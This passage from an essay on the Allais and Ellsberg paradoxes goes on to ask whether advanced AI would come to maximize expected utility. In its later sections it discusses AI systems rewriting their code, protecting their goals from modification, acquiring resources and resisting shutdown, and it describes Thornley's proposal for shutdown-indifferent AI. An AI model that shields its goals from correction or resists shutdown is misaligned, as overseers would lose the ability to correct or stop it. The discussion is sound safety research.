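A third reply is that the psychological cause of these attitudes may reflect a good reason for them. Giving extra weight to the worst result often helps people avoid ruin, so it would be no accident if they had this habit. This gives the Allais preferences less support than it seems to, because ruin is an outcome, and expected utility theory already lets a person assign it a very low utility. A defender still has to justify giving the worst result extra weight after its utility reflects how bad it is.

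Distrust of the odds is a better candidate. Outside the laboratory, a 99% chance is usually an estimate, and a guaranteed payment doesn't depend on whether the estimate is right. People who have learned to value guarantees for this reason are right to do so. But in Allais's problem, the 99% is accurate by stipulation, so this reason can't justify choosing A.

### Certainty and ambiguity compared

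The debunking argument is weaker against the certainty effect than it first looks. Misjudged odds almost certainly produce the effect in some people, but the common-ratio pattern persisted among people who understood their tasks, and those who doubted their choices showed it less. If someone knows that B adds only one percentage point of risk, would value a mirror correctly, and still chooses the guarantee, nobody has found a false belief that explains her choice. A critic then has to argue that a guarantee is a bad reason for choosing, which is what Allais and Samuelson disputed.

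The evidence undermines any argument that the Allais choices are rational because they are popular. People's first answers change with the layout, the stakes and the set of lotteries on offer, and many of the same people choose dominated options. A majority choosing A and D is therefore very weak evidence about whether rationality requires independence.

Ambiguity aversion is easier to explain away, at least when it concerns urns. Some people may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect it is rigged, which is a poor reason when nobody can manipulate the odds. But suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because Halevy's students priced the unknown urn lower even though they chose the winning colour themselves. Difficulty reasoning about two-stage chances explains many of the remaining cases, although not those of the actuaries.

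Comparative ignorance is the most damaging explanation of ambiguity aversion, because an aversion that depends on comparing the ambiguous urn with a known one isn't a response to thin evidence. But experiments haven't settled whether the comparison creates the aversion or only reveals one that people already had.

The defence of ambiguity aversion depends less than Allais's defence of A on the feeling that the debunker attacks. Allais relies on how much the chooser values security, so if a mistake produced that attitude, little of his defence remains. Ellsberg relies on the quality of the chooser's evidence and the size of the stakes, so someone could accept his defence without having any feeling about urns.

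## Whether an advanced AI would come to maximize expected utility

People who violate the expected-utility axioms rarely lose much by it, because hardly anyone sets out to exploit them. Some AI researchers think a capable machine would be different, since it could look for its own weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploited them. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) calls anything that uses up a system's resources without benefiting it, by its own standards, a vulnerability. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste fuel driving in circles.

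Omohundro also describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would remove that habit only if birds often met shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, he argued, would consider situations it had never met and remove its vulnerabilities in advance. He concluded that it would become a rational economic agent whether its engineers had started with a neural network or a theorem-prover. Omohundro (2008) added that such a system would come to represent its goals as a utility function and protect that function from modification.

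*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a similar case without relying on self-improvement. Yudkowsky holds that, according to many separate theorems, an agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility must somewhere be giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return. An advanced AI would not do that, he argues, so it would act as an expected-utility maximizer.

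### Sure losses and the axioms

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about losses. The Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets on which she is sure to lose, but they put no conditions on her preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

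Thornley thinks people in AI safety have overlooked the completeness axiom. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, adding the dollar would make her prefer the egg, so her preferences are incomplete. A trader might get her to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But she can refuse the second swap by following a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. This policy protects her from every such trade, and it never makes her act against a preference, because she had none between the album and the egg.

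A critic objected that a trader could use any gap in the agent's preferences to complete a cycle, since the agent would have no reason to refuse a swap, but the policy gives it a reason. Another critic, replying under the post, proved that an agent which names a price for every swap and can't be money-pumped has no cyclic preferences. He acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. By the end of the exchange the two agreed on most of the facts, including that these theorems can't establish the danger from AI without a separate argument that the AI will have goals.

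Thornley's point applies to ambiguity because an AI that follows Bewley's rule for imprecise beliefs has gaps in its preferences. By following the policy, it could avoid sure losses without ever settling on a single probability for a black ball. It would still turn down some pairs of bets that are favourable together if they were offered separately, and so miss a gain, but it would not be money-pumped.

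The policy doesn't help an AI that makes the Allais choices. At the choice point in the A/B tree, it strictly prefers the gamble to the million, so it can't turn the gamble down without acting against a preference. Here the exploitation argument has to rely on Gustafsson's money pump, which assumes that branches the agent can no longer reach don't matter.

There is also no money pump against violations of continuity. An AI might, for example, pay a penny to avoid any risk of a particular catastrophe, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. It may spend its money unwisely, but it isn't led into a certain loss, and its designers might want it to behave this way.

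### Who would exploit it

Preferences that violate expected utility can expose an AI to a sure loss, but only if someone arranges the trades. The trader has to know the AI's preferences, own what it would trade for and have a reason to bother. These conditions may hold more often for AI systems than for people, since someone who obtained a copy could test it with thousands of offers before making a real one. But anyone who wants an AI's money can also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market to trade against it, and these methods work on expected-utility maximizers too. Engineers with limited time might do better to train the system to recognize fraud than to make it maximize expected utility.

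Organizations can succeed despite having exploitable preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A board of the three that decides by majority vote will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many companies in fiercely competitive markets decide this way, presumably because voting has advantages and nobody offers them a series of trades that would exploit such a cycle.

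More intelligence might make it harder to satisfy the axioms, since an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has noted that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, although the monkeys that violated independence are an exception. Exact expected-utility maximization is also computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail, so even a machine designed for it would have to approximate.

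These objections still allow a weaker claim, that training and competition will push an AI towards obeying the axioms in situations it often meets, especially where mistakes are serious. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a claim of this type, that the arguments describe a force acting on AI systems. But Omohundro attributed this kind of pressure, which works only on situations the system meets, to evolution. His argument about AI also requires the system to repair itself against offers that nobody was likely to make, which it would do only if the repair seemed worthwhile by its own standards.

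### The 2026 dispute over independence

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to derive it from Euclid's other axioms, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it. The post argues that independence is likewise optional, because a resolute chooser can violate it without loss, and recommends giving up expected utility as an account of people, AI systems and possible superintelligences.

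Its main example is ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to whatever you stake or takes away 40%. If you stake everything each time, your average wealth rises by 5% a round, but your typical wealth falls by about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth rate is highest, at about 0.6% a round, if you always stake a quarter of your wealth.

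Commenters pointed out that an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would also stake a quarter. The agent in the example therefore obeys independence and needs no resolve to keep to its plan. The author replied that the two agents differ when gains add instead of multiplying, because ergodicity economics then prescribes risk neutrality. A rule that changes its formula with the type of process can violate independence. But the case for the rule is strongest when gains multiply, and there it leads to the same choices as expected utility.

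The post also claims that ergodicity economics explains Ellsberg's choices. It treats the growth rate from a fixed stake as a concave function of the chance of winning, so that not knowing the chance lowers the average, but the function is a straight line. If you stake 10% of your wealth at even odds, the growth rate is about −0.5% a round when the chance of winning is one-half, and the average over two urns with chances of one-quarter and three-quarters is the same. The post correctly adds that people who know the chance can choose a better stake, but Ellsberg's bettor doesn't choose her stake, and over repeated draws she could learn about the unknown urn.

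The AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked under the post whether AIs that follow independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a market with many kinds of AI. The replies suggested that the answer depends on how one measures control. In the coin game, AIs that stake everything have about 131 times their starting wealth on average after 100 rounds, but the median one has only 0.5% of its starting wealth. AIs that stake a quarter of their wealth have less on average but are almost always richer than those that stake everything. Both kinds of AI maximize expected utility, with different utility functions, so the market would be selecting between attitudes to risk that the axioms already allow.

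A more serious challenge comes from a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which the post quotes. He wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It chooses one policy at the start, covering everything it might observe, and follows it. One commenter answered that such an agent still obeys independence when it chooses among policies, but that depends on how it ranks them.

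### What the agent would do to itself

Suppose an AI, like the chooser in the A/B and C/D trees, squares probabilities and assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. It can rewrite its own code before any ticket is drawn. The table gives the value it now places on what each possible later version of itself would get.

| Later self | A/B tree | Value now | C/D tree | Value now |
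|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, ignores risks already run | B | 0.9901 | D | 0.02 |
| Expected utility, utilities 0, 1 and 2 | B | 0.9901 | D | 0.02 |
| Expected utility, utilities 0, 1 and 1.05 | A | 1 | C | 0.0121 |
| Carries out the plan made at the start | A | 1 | D | 0.02 |

By its present standards, the AI does best by binding itself to its plan. No expected-utility maximizer would choose both A and D, so the AI has no reason to become one if it can bind itself instead. If binding is impossible or would take too many resources, the AI can accept the loss, which is at most 0.0099 units of utility in the A/B tree and zero if it never faces such a tree.

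Gustafsson replies to resolute choosers that binding oneself is an extra option, which someone could charge for. This is a strong reply against people, who mostly can't bind themselves. But an AI with access to its own code may be able to bind itself almost for free. If Gustafsson adds that the AI's old preferences were defective, the AI can agree that they were inconvenient and still prefer the rewrite of its code that best serves those preferences.

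Repairing even a plain inconsistency in an AI's preferences has a drawback by the AI's own standards. If an AI prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a transitive successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers X to Z, it will pay to trade Z for X, which the original AI will regard as paying for something worse. Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals from modification works against his prediction that they will come to maximize expected utility, because an AI with Allais preferences has the same motive to protect those.

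In any single tree, the AI that binds itself would look like an expected-utility maximizer. Its risk function curves upwards, so it lies above each of its tangents. If we replace the function with its tangents at the probabilities in the plan the AI chose, its formula becomes an expected-utility formula with new utilities. Any available plan that beat the chosen one on the new formula would beat it by at least as much on the AI's own formula, so the AI would have chosen that plan instead. In the A/B tree, the new utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 2 and 2, which make A worth 2 and B worth 1.98. In the C/D tree they are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which make C worth 0.022 and D worth 0.04. The AI would not look like an expected-utility maximizer across both trees, because no single set of utilities fits both choices.

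An AI that fixes one plan for its whole existence faces only one decision tree, so an observer of all its behavior could describe it as maximizing a single expected utility. But the utilities would depend on the prospects the AI had when it fixed the plan, and with other prospects it would have acquired different utilities. The timing might also be an accident of training, such as when the system could first edit its own code. Similarly, by Kuzmics's result, an ambiguity-averse AI that trusted and obeyed its own mental coin tosses would act as though it were ambiguity-neutral, so its aversion would not show in its behavior.

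The exploitation argument supports a better conclusion than the one its defenders usually draw. An AI that could bind itself would probably be describable as an expected-utility maximizer while keeping its attitude to risk. As with redescription, this predicts little until we know something about the utility function. The fear that a capable AI would acquire resources and resist shutdown doesn't depend on the independence axiom. Buchak's agent also prefers more money to less, and an AI with that agent's preferences would find power as useful as an expected-utility maximizer would.

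### What language models choose

Nobody programs a language model with a utility function or a risk function, so researchers have to infer its attitudes from its answers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in text, and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. The utility they assigned to a lottery was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. This is the most direct evidence that AI systems move towards expected utility as they become more capable.

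The evidence has two weaknesses as a test of the axioms. First, models sometimes choose an option because of its position on the list, and averaging over both orders turns that habit into a tie. A tie fits a utility function, but it might instead reflect a gap in the model's preferences, and only a test like Thornley's extra dollar would distinguish a gap from indifference. Second, an agent can value lotteries at close to their average and still violate independence. If its risk function is the average of p and p², its valuation of a lottery over two prizes is never off by more than an eighth of the difference between them, yet it shows the common-ratio pattern.

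Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a set of problems from cognitive psychology. It reproduced some of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including the certainty effect, but small changes to familiar problems could cause it to make serious errors, which suggests it was partly repeating text. This makes a model's answers to the Allais problem hard to interpret. Textbooks on decision theory commonly present the problem along with the usual answers and an explanation of what is wrong with them, so a model may be imitating the subjects if it chooses A and D, or Savage if it chooses A and C.

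Imitation can still give a model a real attitude to risk. If a model favours guarantees in problems it has never seen, however they are worded, and also when it manages a budget, then people who rely on it should treat it as cautious. Endorsing that caution requires more, since a model that gives up option A after reading Savage's argument and returns to it after reading Allais's has shown only that it agrees with whichever argument it read last.

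### Choosing an attitude to risk

If training doesn't force one attitude to risk on an AI, its developers have to choose one. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán ask in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) what attitudes to risk should guide systems that act with little supervision, and what limits developers should set. An AI that invests for a user might copy her attitude, and would then make the Allais choices if she stands by them. Buchak has argued that when we decide for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. An AI that followed her rule would start out cautious and become bolder as it learned about its user.

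Running many copies of an AI complicates this. Take again the agent who squares probabilities, and who refuses a single toss that wins $2 or loses $1 but accepts a batch of 100. If a company runs 100 copies of such an AI and each refuses one toss, the company gives up a batch worth about $41.50 under the same risk function. Copies that each act for a different user lack this reason to accept, because no user receives the total. And if all 100 copies would bet on the same toss, perhaps because they share a mistaken belief, the company faces a single gamble of winning $200 or losing $100, which is worth −$25 under that function. The right attitude to risk for each copy therefore depends on who bears the results and how much the copies' errors coincide.

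Designers may also want AI systems to depart from expected utility so that they are easier to control. Thornley has since proposed deliberately violating completeness by training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. Such a system wouldn't give up anything to prevent or cause its own shutdown. This lack of preference has to survive further training and any changes the system makes to itself, so the proposal would fail if advanced AI systems came to have complete preferences.
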